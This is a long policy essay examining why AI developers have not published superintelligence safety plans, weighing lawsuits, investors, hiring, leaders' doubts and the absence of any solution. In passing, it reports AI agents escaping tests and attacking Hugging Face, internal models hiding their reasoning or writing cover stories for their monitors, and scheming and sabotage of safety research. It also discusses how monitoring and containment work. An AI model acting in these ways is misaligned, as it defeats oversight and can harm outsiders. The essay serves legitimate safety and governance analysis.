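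The test is weak, since other news may have raised the price. Investors might also expect the pause to be short, or think that a company with models too powerful to release must be ahead of its rivals. They could react very differently to a halt of a year or more. Mills reports that Anthropic has committed about $750 billion to computing, that some of its contracts require minimum payments regardless of demand, and that missing certain obligations could trigger defaults elsewhere. By Mowshowitz's count, it had $131 billion on hand before the offering. Anthropic could survive a delay of a few months, but has good reason to worry about promising a halt with no end date.

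Investors have little formal power to stop Anthropic from publishing a plan or carrying one out. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company owned by the founders has 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust can choose a majority of the board. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. If the board halted training to protect the public, it could therefore defend that decision to angry shareholders more easily than an ordinary company's board could.

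However, the same structure does not force Anthropic to stop when it should. Experts told the Associated Press that the structure gives the company wide leeway in measuring whether it is benefiting society. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, said that "the real test" comes when the public benefit becomes costly (ABC News, *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, 2026). Investors can still pressure the company through its share price, because Anthropic may need to raise more money and its employees may care what their shares are worth.

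### SpaceX and OpenAI

SpaceX, which has owned the AI developer xAI since February 2026, held a record-breaking offering a few months before Anthropic's. It initially raised $75 billion, and the total rose to $86.2 billion after its banks used their option to sell extra shares. Ortutay reports that risk factors took up 38 of the filing's more than 250 pages, or about 15%, compared with 28% for Anthropic.

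Investors gave the two companies similar amounts of money, although FLI found no strategy for superintelligence at xAI and gave it an F on existential safety. This suggests that investors as a whole don't much reward or punish AI companies for talking about catastrophic risk. The comparison is loose, because people who invested in SpaceX were also buying a rocket and satellite business and may have cared little about xAI's safety policies.

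Large public investors did object to how SpaceX would be governed after its offering. In May, Levine joined New York State's comptroller and the head of CalPERS, California's main public pension fund, in a letter warning that the company's reported governance structure would favor management more than any other that had reached US public markets at that scale (NYC Comptroller, 2026). Their funds together held more than $1 trillion. SpaceX still raised a record sum. A superintelligence safety plan would also have to address the question they raised, which was who controls the company.

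OpenAI was also preparing an offering but decided to delay it. It therefore still has potential buyers to reassure, and it has no safe harbor for anything it says in connection with the sale. These worries did not stop its leaders from calling on November 30 for all developers to accept limits on how capable superintelligence becomes. Unlike a promise to stop alone, limits on every developer would not put OpenAI at a disadvantage. The proposal is therefore what one would expect from a company that is willing to discuss danger with investors but wary of telling them it might fall behind.

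Some critics suspect that AI companies warn about danger because it helps them sell shares. A model powerful enough to threaten humanity also sounds like it could make a lot of money. Darren Jones, a British minister who called for a treaty on superintelligence, wrote that the debate ranged from fears of "the end of humanity" to claims of "marketing hype" before AI companies go public, as quoted in City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the Associated Press that talk of existential risk distracts from existing harms, such as the use of AI in war.

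Anthropic replied that it has been calling for regulation for several years, and its staff were worried about extinction long before it had shares to sell. The critics still have a point about incentives, because a company can gain attention and perhaps investors by describing a danger in general terms, but gains much less by saying when it would stop. This might explain why the companies have written so much more about the danger than about when they would stop.

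### Whether a plan helps with hiring

Researchers who worry about superintelligence should prefer to work for a company with a good plan. Some evidence suggests that they already choose employers partly on safety reputation. According to the website The State of AI, Jacob Coxon joined Anthropic in 2026 because of its safety reputation. Jan Leike joined Anthropic within weeks of leaving OpenAI. The RSP also seems to have helped Anthropic recruit.

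A reputation for safety may also attract people who build more capable models. Mikhail Samin, a critic of Anthropic, claims in *Mikhail Samin's Shortform* that dozens of people at Anthropic do this work but would refuse to do it at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, because they think the world is better off with Anthropic at the frontier. Samin thinks they are mistaken and that Anthropic's participation in the race makes a catastrophe more likely. He does not explain how he arrived at the number. But if it is even roughly right, Anthropic's reputation helps it both work on safety and compete.

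Hiring data are consistent with this. In 2025 the venture capital firm SignalFire reported that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to move the other way. Between Google DeepMind and Anthropic, the ratio was almost 11 to one in Anthropic's favour. The figures do not record motives, which might include safety but also faster growth, better-liked products or the prospect of valuable shares. They also predate the 2026 rewrite of the RSP and that year's resignations.

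Experiments in other industries can separate these motives more clearly. For *Toward an Understanding of Corporate Social Responsibility* (2019), Hedblom, Hickman and List set up their own firm and varied its job advertisements. Describing the work as socially responsible brought in 25% more applicants, about as many as a 36% pay increase would have. The people it attracted were also more productive. The job was temporary, so the results may not apply to careers at AI companies, where pay is very high and applicants can find out a lot about their employer. The experiment also tested a general claim to do good, which isn't evidence that applicants would respond to a detailed plan.

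A plan could also discourage people from joining. Some talented researchers think the danger is exaggerated and want to work wherever progress is fastest. They may avoid a company that has promised to stop at a certain point, and a halt would leave some of them with much less to do. Employees who own shares have the same financial reasons as other investors to dislike such a promise. A developer that hired mostly from these groups might lose more recruits than it gained by publishing a strict plan.

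A safety plan that attracts recruits also creates a risk for the developer. People who join because of the plan are more likely than others to notice when the company breaks it, and to resign publicly over it. They may also know enough about the company's work to make their criticism hard to dismiss. A developer that never made a promise can still disappoint its staff, but they will have more trouble explaining to outsiders what it did wrong.

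### The resignations of 2026

Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, a few months after joining. He warned in a post on X that AI companies are "gambling with our lives" (Semafor, *How do you price the end of the world?*, 2026) and called for a pause in development. He said neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Still, he described Anthropic's safety work as sincere but hard to protect while competitors moved ahead.

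By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had resigned as well. He called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary. xAI, which has made fewer safety promises than either company, has also lost staff.

These departures do not show that publishing a plan drives people to leave. Judging by their public statements, neither Coxon nor Robinson seems to have resigned because their company broke a specific published commitment. Coxon objected to the race itself, and Robinson objected to a culture. A company could face such complaints with or without a plan. Leike's 2024 resignation fits the theory better, because he complained about a shortage of computing power after OpenAI had publicly promised his team a share of it.

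The resignations also did less damage to the companies than one might expect. The Associated Press reported that Anthropic and OpenAI used Coxon's post to highlight their safety efforts and present themselves as cautious leaders. Anthropic's offering went ahead two months later.

On October 8, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, made a more general case against working at these companies in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. If many researchers agreed with him, a reputation for being more careful than its competitors would no longer help a company recruit them.

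The main objection is that if everyone who worries about safety leaves, the people who remain will build the same systems with less care. Karnofsky's account of the RSP partly supports this, because the public goals he describes would have been less useful without anyone inside to push for them. But staff who stay to influence a company need a way to tell whether they are succeeding. A superintelligence safety plan would give them one by stating in advance what the company will do when safety requires sacrifices.

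For companies that compete for these researchers, hiring is therefore more a reason to publish a plan than to avoid one. Anthropic seems to have the most to gain, because it has recruited heavily on its reputation, and also the most to lose if it breaks another promise. Hiring gives a developer much less reason to publish if its leaders and staff do not think superintelligence is especially dangerous.

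## Leaders who doubt that superhuman AI is a special danger

If a company's leaders doubt that superhuman AI is especially dangerous, they have little reason to write a safety plan for it. They may care about safety and still expect that the usual methods of testing a product, monitoring it in use and fixing what goes wrong will be enough.

Ordinary product safety methods work for car brakes because brakes behave the same whether or not engineers are testing them, most early failures are small enough to learn from, and the manufacturer can recall the car. A superhuman AI might recognize a test and behave well until it ended. Its first serious failure might be too large to recover from, and it might resist a recall. This would be a distinctive risk, one that arises because a system outthinks its overseers and that ordinary product safety would miss. A chatbot that gives bad medical advice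 is also dangerous, but testers can find that fault by asking it medical questions.

A system does not need to be superintelligent to get around ordinary testing. For years, Volkswagen's diesel cars ran software that recognized emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. Engineers wrote that software on purpose, but a capable AI model might learn to do something similar without anyone intending it.

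A leader who thinks superhuman AI is unlikely to be a special danger can still have reason to plan for it. Suppose a plan costs $20 million and removes one hundredth of the risk of a catastrophe that would cost the world $1 trillion. The plan is worth its cost if the chance of catastrophe is above 0.2%. For a company worth $10 billion that counts only its own losses, the chance would have to be above 20%. These figures are invented, but mild doubt seems enough to explain a leader's silence only if the leader ignores most of the harm to other people. A leader who counted all of that harm would have to be nearly certain that no catastrophe would happen to decide against a plan.

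### Doubt that superintelligence is coming

Arthur Mensch, the chief executive of Mistral, is the most openly dismissive of the nine developers' leaders. In April 2024 he said that "the whole AGI rhetoric is about creating God" and that, as an atheist, he did not believe in AGI. The Future of Life Institute cites an interview in which he called the discussion of existential risk "ill defined" and short of scientific evidence. In Le Monde in February 2026, he said warnings about extreme risks were often "distraction tactics". He was more worried about AI's influence on how people think and vote, and he suspected large companies of exaggerating the danger to win rules that would shut out smaller rivals.

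He has not softened his position since. In September he told CNBC that the American safety debate had been a cover for his rivals' "negligence" and that Mistral would not slow down (Constantin 2026, *'A cover for the negligence'*).

Some experts who do not run AI companies have similar doubts. Michael I. Jordan, a machine learning pioneer at a French public research institute, calls superintelligence "a science-fiction term" in an interview with Cerf (2026), *Michael I. Jordan on AI*. He does not mind people discussing it as science fiction, but thinks it does harm as the dominant way of talking about AI. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, has argued for years that language models alone will not reach human-level intelligence.

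The doubters are right that nobody can experiment on a system that does not exist. A company that planned for every speculative danger would also have less time for the harms its products are already causing.

But a superintelligence only has to outperform people, not be godlike, and a system that was superhuman only at hacking could already be hard to contain. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's Mythos model found thousands of previously unknown software flaws across nearly every major operating system and browser, and wrote working attacks without human guidance. This makes it harder to call the abilities people worry about imaginary, though it is not evidence that Mythos wanted to escape.

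In October, Mensch predicted that Mistral would catch up with the American giants within months, while playing down apocalyptic risks, according to Journal du Net's *Arthur Mensch affirme que Mistral va rattraper les géants américains de l'IA* (2026). This forecast is compatible with believing that his rivals are not close to superintelligence. But if he is right about the timing, Mistral will soon have models about as capable as the ones that escaped from OpenAI's tests in July, and it will need to address that problem whatever he thinks of AGI.

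Mistral has also signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments from the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, in which companies promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks. FLI found that it had not published one. Mensch's doubts might explain the missing framework, though they do not explain why Mistral signed the commitments.

### Control by design

LeCun also thinks people can build AI that stays under control. He was Meta's chief AI scientist until November 2025 and now has his own company, AMI Labs. In a 2022 paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, he proposed a system that predicts the consequences of its possible actions and picks the ones with the lowest cost. Engineers would hard-wire part of that cost, so the system could not unlearn it. A household robot, for instance, could have a very high fixed cost for swinging a knife near a person.

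This has an advantage over training a model on examples and hoping it picks up the right values. Engineers choose the limits directly, and the system takes them into account every time it plans.

The robot still has to learn what a person is and predict where the knife will go. A fixed penalty gives no protection if the prediction is wrong, or if the robot finds a harmful plan that the engineers never thought to penalize. A superhuman planner would be more likely to find such a plan because it would consider far more plans than its designers could. The leading developers also build their agents on language models, so LeCun's design does not make those agents safer.

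LeCun does not think the recent escapes are evidence against his view. In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026), he said OpenAI's agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" when they attacked Hugging Face. He blamed "leaky and horribly designed" sandboxes and said many AI labs do not understand cybersecurity. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent likewise held OpenAI's management responsible. An OpenAI safety researcher had made the same complaint about cybersecurity that week, but called it one of the main reasons AI might do great harm.

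LeCun is probably right that better sandboxes would have stopped these agents, but it is less clear why that should be comforting. If leading companies cannot build a secure sandbox for today's models, it is reasonable to ask how they will build one for a model that is better than they are at finding security holes. And if an agent can attack another company while doing what it was asked, obedience alone does not make it safe.

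A company that agreed with LeCun could still publish a description of its controllable design and how it had tested that design. This would be much of the technical part of a superintelligence safety plan.

### Safety through wide distribution

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has worried more about who controls powerful AI than about the AI itself. In his July 2024 essay *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, he argued that openly released models are safer than closed ones because more people can inspect them and no single company can keep the power to itself. On a podcast that year, he said he stayed up at night worrying about an untrustworthy government or company getting a very strong AI. He took bioweapons seriously, but called deception by AI a longer-term, theoretical risk.

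The case for giving many organizations superintelligence is strongest when the danger comes from people misusing it. Outsiders can do little to stop a company from abusing a superintelligence if they have nothing comparable. When thousands of organizations have similar systems, they can check each other, and outside researchers can look for faults that the developer missed.

Wide distribution could make loss of control more likely, though. Suppose every organization running a superhuman model has a 0.1% chance each year of losing control of it, independently of the others. With ten such organizations, the chance that at least one loses control in a given year is about 1%. With 1,000, it is about 63%. Wide distribution is safe only if the other systems can reliably contain the one that escapes. They may not be able to, since defenders have to protect everything and an attacker needs only one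 weakness. Copies of the same model might also share the same fault, so the systems meant to contain the escape could fail too.

Zuckerberg has since become more cautious. He wrote in his July 2025 essay *Personal Superintelligence* that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source", though he still wanted to make the technology available to as many people as possible. His chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, has gone further. Before joining Meta, Wang co-wrote a paper that called superintelligence "inescapably a matter of national security", and in 2026 he said it was important to take superintelligence seriously and rebuild one's other assumptions around it.

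Wang has also suggested that the market will make Meta act responsibly, because people will not trust an irresponsible company with a personal AI. That may work for privacy, which customers understand and care about, but they cannot judge whether people will be able to shut down a future model.

### "Everyone's job is safety"

In February 2026, after former employees criticized his company xAI, Elon Musk gave another reason for not having a separate safety effort. Replying to a post by the blogger thezvi that included some of their comments, he said that "everyone's job is safety", in contrast to "some fake department with no power to assuage the concerns of outsiders", as thezvi recounts in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*. Musk added that neither Tesla nor SpaceX has a safety team, and that they make the safest car and the safest rocket.

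Musk has a point that safety departments can be weak. OpenAI's Superalignment team, for example, struggled to get the computing power the company had promised it. An engineer who is responsible for the safety of her own code may do more good than a separate team with little influence.

However, thezvi points out that Tesla has an environmental, health and safety team, and SpaceX has teams for flight safety and mission assurance. Everyone can share responsibility for safety while a few people work on it full time, as companies do with security or legal compliance.

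Rockets are also a poor precedent because SpaceX has a written rule for halting them, while xAI has none for superintelligence. SpaceX has learned a lot by blowing up test vehicles, which works because the explosions happen in places the company has cleared. It must also show US regulators beforehand how it will protect the public, and that usually includes rules for destroying a rocket that goes off course.

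### The dispute at xAI

Musk was responding to comments that followed a series of departures from xAI. Two founders had left within two days that month, and half of the original twelve were now gone. One of the two was Jimmy Ba, who had led research and safety, according to *X-odus* (Nolan, 2026).

Two former employees then spoke anonymously to The Verge, as Tangermann reports in *Former xAI Staffers Say They Were Burned Out by the Company's Carelessness*. One called safety "a dead org at xAI". The other said there was "zero safety whatsoever in the company" and that Musk was trying to make the model "more unhinged" because he regarded safety as censorship. This person also said that engineers put changes straight into the live product, and that for a long time no human reviewed them. Musk posted a new organization chart that did not show a safety team.

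Musk said xAI had reorganized to "improve speed of execution" and had to part with some people, according to The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns*. The departures do not prove him wrong. SpaceX had just absorbed xAI, so some staff may have left because they could now cash in their shares. Nolan found no clear reason for the exits, and two anonymous critics may not speak for everyone who left.

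Other evidence supports the critics, though. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a safety report, although it said it had evaluated the model internally (Nolan, 2025, *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*). Devin Kim, a former engineer, alleges in a lawsuit that the company fired him in September 2025, shortly before he was due to present safety problems to its leaders (Bloomberg, 2026, *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety*). FLI found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI. In its written risk framework, xAI says it may fully shut down a system in an emergency, but FLI found nothing in the framework that ties dangerous-capability test results to release decisions.

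Most of the public complaints concern ordinary product safety. Grok praised Hitler in the summer of 2025, and later that year users had it produce sexual images of real people without their consent, including, allegedly, images of children. If making safety everyone's job worked well, it should have prevented these failures, because testers could have found them without having to outsmart the model.

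### Why Musk is the hard case

Musk feared superhuman AI long before he had a company building it. He called AI humanity's "biggest existential threat" in 2014, and in 2017 he tweeted that it posed "vastly more risk than North Korea". He also called for a pause in development before he launched xAI, according to Fortune (2023). In 2024 he put the chance of AI going bad at 10–20%. He told a jury in 2026 that it could kill everyone, and in September he backed Amodei's call for a slowdown (Gulf News' *Anthropic boss calls for AI slowdown, Altman and Musk agree*).

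So disbelief in the danger cannot explain why xAI has no plan. Fatalism may explain it in part. In the podcast that thezvi reviews, Musk said it would be "foolish to assume that there's any way to maintain control" over AI with vastly more intelligence than humanity. He thinks people can still try to give it good values. He wants xAI's models to care about understanding the universe, and he expects a curious AI to keep humans around because they are more interesting than rocks.

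thezvi objects that beating rocks is a low bar. An AI that wanted interesting things to study might create something it found more interesting than people, or keep people in conditions they would hate. An AI that wanted to predict where humanity was going would find the question easiest if humanity were gone.

A plan would be useful even on Musk's assumptions. If nobody can correct a superintelligence once it exists, its developer has only one chance to give it the right values and should be able to explain how it will check them before then. Believing that a superintelligence can't be controlled is a reason to leave a shutdown procedure out of the plan, but it makes it more important to include a rule for when to stop development.

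His support for a slowdown is weak evidence about his priorities. Former xAI staff described the company as stuck trying to catch up, and a company that is behind may gain if everyone slows down. But the same logic would apply to Mistral, and Mensch refused to support one, so commercial position alone does not seem to determine what these leaders say.

### Sincere and convenient doubt

Self-interest usually biases people's judgment without their intending it, so leaders who profit from AI may sincerely doubt its dangers. In a 1995 experiment, Linda Babcock and colleagues gave pairs of participants the same file on a traffic accident and had them negotiate a settlement as plaintiff and defendant. They also asked each participant to predict what a judge would award. Plaintiffs predicted higher awards than defendants did, even though participants could earn money for an accurate guess. When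 participants learned their role before reading the file, 28% of pairs failed to settle, compared with 6% when they learned it afterwards.

Having a side changed how people read the evidence, and they seem to have believed what they said, so it matters whether a leader's doubts came before his stake in AI. This is less of a concern for Jordan, who was criticizing the hype around the term "artificial intelligence" in 2019 and does not run an AI developer. Zuckerberg called doomsday talk about AI irresponsible in 2017, well before Meta set out to build superintelligence, but Facebook already depended on AI by then. Mensch's recorded doubts date from 2024 onward, after he had co-founded Mistral, so we can't tell from them which came first. LeCun kept his views when he left Meta, which counts in his favor, but his new company would benefit if investors concluded that language models were a dead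 end.

Another test is whether leaders say the same things in private. There is more evidence about the private views of people who fear AI than of those who doubt the danger. Forlini cites a Financial Times report that some staff at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Britain's AI Security Institute have sought counseling or taken time off because they fear their work could cause serious harm. That is hard to explain as marketing. LeCun attributes the fear to paranoia but accepts that it is real. No comparable evidence about Mensch or Zuckerberg has come out. Lawsuits might eventually reveal some, as they revealed Brockman's diary.

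It also matters whether these leaders revise their doubts in response to evidence. Zuckerberg seemed to, but he became more careful about open release just as Meta started spending heavily on superintelligence and had more to lose by giving models away. Altman moved in the opposite direction as OpenAI grew. He talked about "lights out for all of us" in early 2023, but by 2025 he expected the arrival of superintelligence to feel "impressive but manageable". In September 2026, two months after OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, he agreed with Amodei's call for a slowdown, as Gulf News reported. This change is easier to attribute to evidence than his earlier one, because a slowdown would constrain his own company.

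LeCun's explanation for the escapes is testable. If bad sandboxes are the whole problem, escapes should become rare once companies build good ones, even as models improve. A doubter who wanted to show good faith could publish a prediction like this in a page or two and say what result would change his mind.

### How incentives select for doubt

A leader who sees no special danger in superhuman AI has no reason to write a safety plan for it. This disbelief is not strictly an incentive, which would be a benefit the company gets from staying silent, such as avoiding a lawsuit. Protecting companies from lawsuits over their plans would therefore do little to change the leader's behavior.

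Incentives can still affect who becomes a leader. Suppose 100 people could run an AI company, and half of them think superhuman AI is especially dangerous. If 40 of the doubters would take the job but only ten of the worriers would, about 80% of the leaders will be doubters, without anyone changing their mind. Investors can strengthen this effect by backing founders who promise not to slow down, and companies can strengthen it by making life difficult for staff who raise concerns. Two of xAI's founders, Igor Babuschkin and Tony Wu, had signed a 2023 statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. Both have since left the company. Neither is known to have left over safety, but their departures changed the mix of opinion among its leaders.

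However, selection has not filled the leading companies with doubters. Altman, Amodei and Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, all signed the same statement. Worried people do start AI companies, often because they think someone less careful will build the technology otherwise. Competition may therefore select for leaders who believe that the danger is real and that their own company reduces it, and such leaders cannot say they saw no need for a plan.

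## The possibility that there is no plan to publish

Leaders who take the danger seriously may still have no plan, because nobody knows how to make a superintelligence safe. If that is the whole reason, the companies are not hiding anything, and legal protection would not lead them to publish a plan. Lawsuits, investors and critics would then matter much less than the earlier explanations suggest.

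### What the developers say they don't know

Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of Anthropic's RSP, says it is very uncertain how big the risks from misaligned superintelligence are and how to reduce them. Some of the main risks may appear only in highly advanced systems, which makes them hard to study beforehand. He sees a real chance that research will lead to a very strong understanding of the problem, perhaps because AI speeds up the work, but also a real chance that developers will be able to make only an educated guess about the danger.

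In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) describes two main ways of training models to behave well, each with a serious weakness. Developers can reward good behavior during training, but a model may not apply the lesson in new situations. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for instance, kept to a rule against manipulating people while ignoring other limits. Developers can also use training text that encourages good values, but if they train the model hard enough on difficult goals, it can learn to bend its good-sounding reasoning to achieve those goals.

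OpenAI has no satisfactory theory of how a model will generalize from its training, so it relies on checking what models do. Its main method is chain-of-thought monitoring, which means reading the reasoning a model writes out as it works. Pachocki reports that this is becoming less reliable because newer models can do more without writing anything down and are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning. He believes no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

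*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates inside the two companies. They said many employees no longer believe the strongest internal models can be released safely, and that these models had been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Some models had hidden their reasoning or written a cover story for the people monitoring them. Some insiders think researchers can fix this, while others want the companies to stop training new models.

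The sources are anonymous, and a couple of dozen people are too few to show how common these doubts are among thousands of employees. Worried staff may be more willing to talk to a reporter. But neither company's reply disputed the basic problem. Anthropic said the hardest safety work was still ahead, and OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. The models in question are not superintelligent, so a company struggling to control them is very unlikely to have a finished method for controlling something much more capable.

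Disagreement among staff could also partly explain why companies have not published plans. A company whose researchers cannot agree on whether to train the next model may have no shared plan to publish. But its leaders still have to decide whether to train it, and they could explain how they make that decision.

### How much proof would be enough

Some safety researchers want companies to make a high-assurance safety case before they build or use very powerful AI. Such a case would show that an existential catastrophe is very unlikely, and others could audit it. If the standard were a total risk below 0.25%, and the system outperformed top experts at almost all intellectual work, the company would have to show that nobody could steal the system and that its insiders could not use it to seize power. It would also have to rule out scheming, in which a model pretends to be aligned while it pursues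 other aims.

The risk of theft alone might make the case fail, because preventing theft would probably require a level of security that RAND says is not currently possible. Scheming may be harder still to address. Even if tests went unusually well and lowered the estimated chance of scheming to 3%, safeguards that stopped a scheming model from causing a catastrophe 90% of the time would leave a risk of 0.3%, which is still too high. The company would also have to trust those tests, although a scheming model would have a strong incentive to pass them.

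AI might speed up the research needed to close these gaps. If research ran at three times its current pace for one year and ten times for the next, researchers could do 13 years of work in two. If delays halved that, they would still do six and a half years of work. But five of those years would come from the faster systems used in the second year, and the company would need good evidence that those systems had not sabotaged the work.

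These numbers are only illustrative, but they show why skeptics expect companies to fall short if superhuman AI arrives within a few years. They also doubt that a company would stop if it fell short. Closing the gaps could take many years, after which the company would have no chance of competing, and leaders tend to think their own company is more responsible than its rivals. Anthropic's recent training delay is a weak counterexample because it may last only a few months.

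All this is a good reason for not publishing a proof of safety, but a plan does not have to include one.

### Learning from each release

Another defense is that a detailed plan would be worthless in a field that changes this quickly, and that companies should learn as they go. OpenAI states this view best in *How we think about safety and alignment*, the web page it cited to FLI.

OpenAI used to expect AGI to arrive as a sudden break with earlier systems, so it treated those systems with great caution. It at first held back GPT-2, an early language model, for fear of misuse. It now sees the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. If progress is that gradual, each system helps developers predict the next, and releasing it lets them see what goes wrong and gives society time to adapt. OpenAI therefore prefers incremental steps to "working backward from hypothetical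 end states".

Recent history partly supports this. Chain-of-thought monitoring became OpenAI's main way of checking its models only after the company developed models that reason in writing. A detailed plan written in 2021 would probably not have included this method.

However, a company can't learn from releasing a model it keeps internal, and Mills reports a debate over whether to keep future frontier models inside the companies. OpenAI allows for this, saying it might test risky models in secure settings, limit them to trusted users, or release tools an AI has developed instead of the AI itself. It would still learn something from those options, but the attack on Hugging Face came from unreleased models, so mistakes in testing can also hurt outsiders.

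The approach also depends on each system resembling the next. OpenAI cautions that lessons from earlier models are not definitive for later ones. Pachocki expects the next few years to bring jumps in capability at least as large as recent ones, with AI doing more to develop its successors. Larger jumps mean a company can learn less about its next system from its last one. OpenAI hopes to use AI's own intelligence to align a superintelligence, but says this is "not yet proven".

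Critics responded fairly well to the publication of this unfinished approach. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, thezvi disputes several of the approach's key assumptions but calls OpenAI's recent openness helpful and refreshing. *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that campaigns against building superintelligence, also disagrees with the strategy but welcomes its publication. So a company can get some credit for an incomplete document even from its opponents, although Florida later quoted the same page in its lawsuit.

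### A plan written by outsiders

Nobody has worked out how to control superintelligence. In *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, the AI Futures Project complains that the industry has convinced itself it can do so "on the fly". The group spent about a year writing an alternative, called Plan A, which is a year-by-year scenario of what it thinks should happen.

In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a reckless race. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by a blogger who wrote some of the text, explains how each country could check on the other. They would take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, trace existing ones through sales records, and move them all to data centers that both sides can inspect. The group estimates that inspectors could find 98.5% of existing chips, and that a country secretly using the rest would need more than a decade to build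 an AI that gave it a decisive advantage.

The two countries would then raise a shared limit on AI capabilities, and pause in the mid-2030s at about the level of the best human minds. Because they would not assume that these systems were aligned, they would keep them in data centers with connections so slow that copying a model out would take decades. They would also have AIs from other companies and countries watch the systems and report anything suspicious to people.

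The AIs would spend the following years working on alignment. Around 2040, once people were very certain that the AIs were aligned, governments would give them the final say over dangers such as nuclear weapons, while people continued to run day-to-day policy. The group does not want to wait much longer, because treaties tend to break down, and better chips and algorithms would eventually let people train dangerous AI in secret.

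The plan therefore covers control, halting and governance, the three parts that FLI looks for. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* says the basic idea of an arms control deal is old and simple, and that the group is trying to work out how to implement it. Larsen (2026), in *Plan A*, says nobody has publicly worked through a rival proposal as a scenario in nearly as much depth. He co-wrote the plan, but he also lists a good deal of research it still needs.

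The plan's largest gap is alignment, which it leaves mostly to future AIs. People would have to get honest research out of systems they did not fully trust, then use it to make those systems more trustworthy. Astral Codex Ten gives reasons to think this could work, such as tight containment and constant testing, but nobody has shown that it would.

The plan also depends on politics. It assumes that the US government makes only good decisions, though the group tries to portray other countries realistically. Critics worry that the deal would leave the world with a huge stock of chips that countries could quickly use in an AI race if the deal collapsed. To address this, the group proposes ensuring that each side could destroy the other's chips. Another worry is that publishing all AI research, as the plan requires, could help people make existing downloadable models more dangerous.

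*AI 2040* shows that people can write a detailed plan without having solved alignment, by specifying what should happen until someone does. It does not show that anyone can make superintelligence safe, and no company could carry out the plan alone. But a developer could use some of its elements for its own models, such as a limit on capability, containment measures and a point at which to pause.

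A large developer should also find this easier than the AI Futures Project did, because it has far more staff and can study its own unreleased models. But the AI Futures Project has no product to halt and no shareholders to alarm, and nobody will sue it for failing to follow its own scenario. This suggests that incentives are the reason companies have not written something similar.

### What ignorance does not explain

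A company that does not know how to make superintelligence safe could still publish which problems it has not solved, what it would try and when it would stop. Medical researchers similarly run a drug trial because they do not know whether the drug works, but they often decide beforehand what results would make them end it early.

Even without a theory of alignment, a developer could, for example, plant 200 acts of sabotage in a model's work and promise to halt training if its monitors caught fewer than 190. The threshold might be wrong, and the model might behave differently outside the test, so the developer would also have to say what it would do if it stopped trusting the result.

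Some developers publish a fair amount about what they lack and what they would try. Pachocki's essay covers both, and Anthropic warned investors that its safeguards were incomplete. These developers say much less about when they would stop. Pachocki writes that OpenAI will hold back further scaling "as needed", but does not say what would make it necessary.

Developers may also lack a plan partly because they do not know what it should say. Karnofsky has very low confidence that he could specify when a company should pause unilaterally, because the answer depends on the political situation and on what evidence would persuade other people. He also expects a long "grey zone" in which a company can show neither that its AI is safe nor that it is dangerous. Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months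 later, despite work that included a randomized trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

However, Karnofsky also has a private document about the circumstances he thinks would call for a pause, and says he may adapt it for publication. One employee's notes are not a company plan, and he may not have had time to finish them. But they show that someone can have useful thoughts about when to pause without being sure of the answer. His main worry is that Anthropic would be committed to a rule that turns out to be bad, and labelling the published version provisional would address that.

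A company could also say whether, in the grey zone, it would stop until it had good evidence of safety or continue until it had good evidence of danger. It could say this without knowing how to align a superintelligence. But the first answer might worry investors, and the second could look terrible to a regulator or a jury, so a company has a reason to give neither.

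## Which explanation fits which company

A company without a published plan could be silent for any of the reasons above, so its silence is weak evidence about its motives. Suppose a company is equally likely to fear lawsuits or to have no plan. If it feared lawsuits, it would have a 90% chance of publishing nothing, and if it had no plan, a 95% chance. Its silence would then raise the probability that it has no plan from 50% to only about 51%.

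Suppose someone leaks a memo in which the company's lawyers advise against publishing. A company that feared lawsuits might have a 40% chance of producing such a memo, and a company with no plan might have a 2% chance. The probability that the company fears lawsuits then rises to about 95%. These figures are invented, and nobody has leaked a memo like this, but weaker evidence of the same kind exists for most of the companies.

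### What each explanation predicts

| Explanation | What it predicts | Why the same evidence could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding accountability | Wording softens as a promised limit gets close | The company may have learned that the limit was badly chosen |
| Fear of lawsuits | Public text is hedged, and private documents go further | Uncertain researchers also hedge, and companies keep details private to protect trade secrets |
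| Signals to investors | Safety documents change around fundraising | A company that raises money often will make some changes near a funding round by chance |
| Signals to recruits | Companies are more open where rival employers compete on safety | A company with many worried researchers might publish more anyway |
| Doubt about the danger | The company is silent even when speaking is cheap, and has few safety staff | A leader who fears AI but puts speed first would look much the same |
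| No plan exists | Insiders say that nobody has an answer | Uncertainty is also a convenient reason to avoid making promises |

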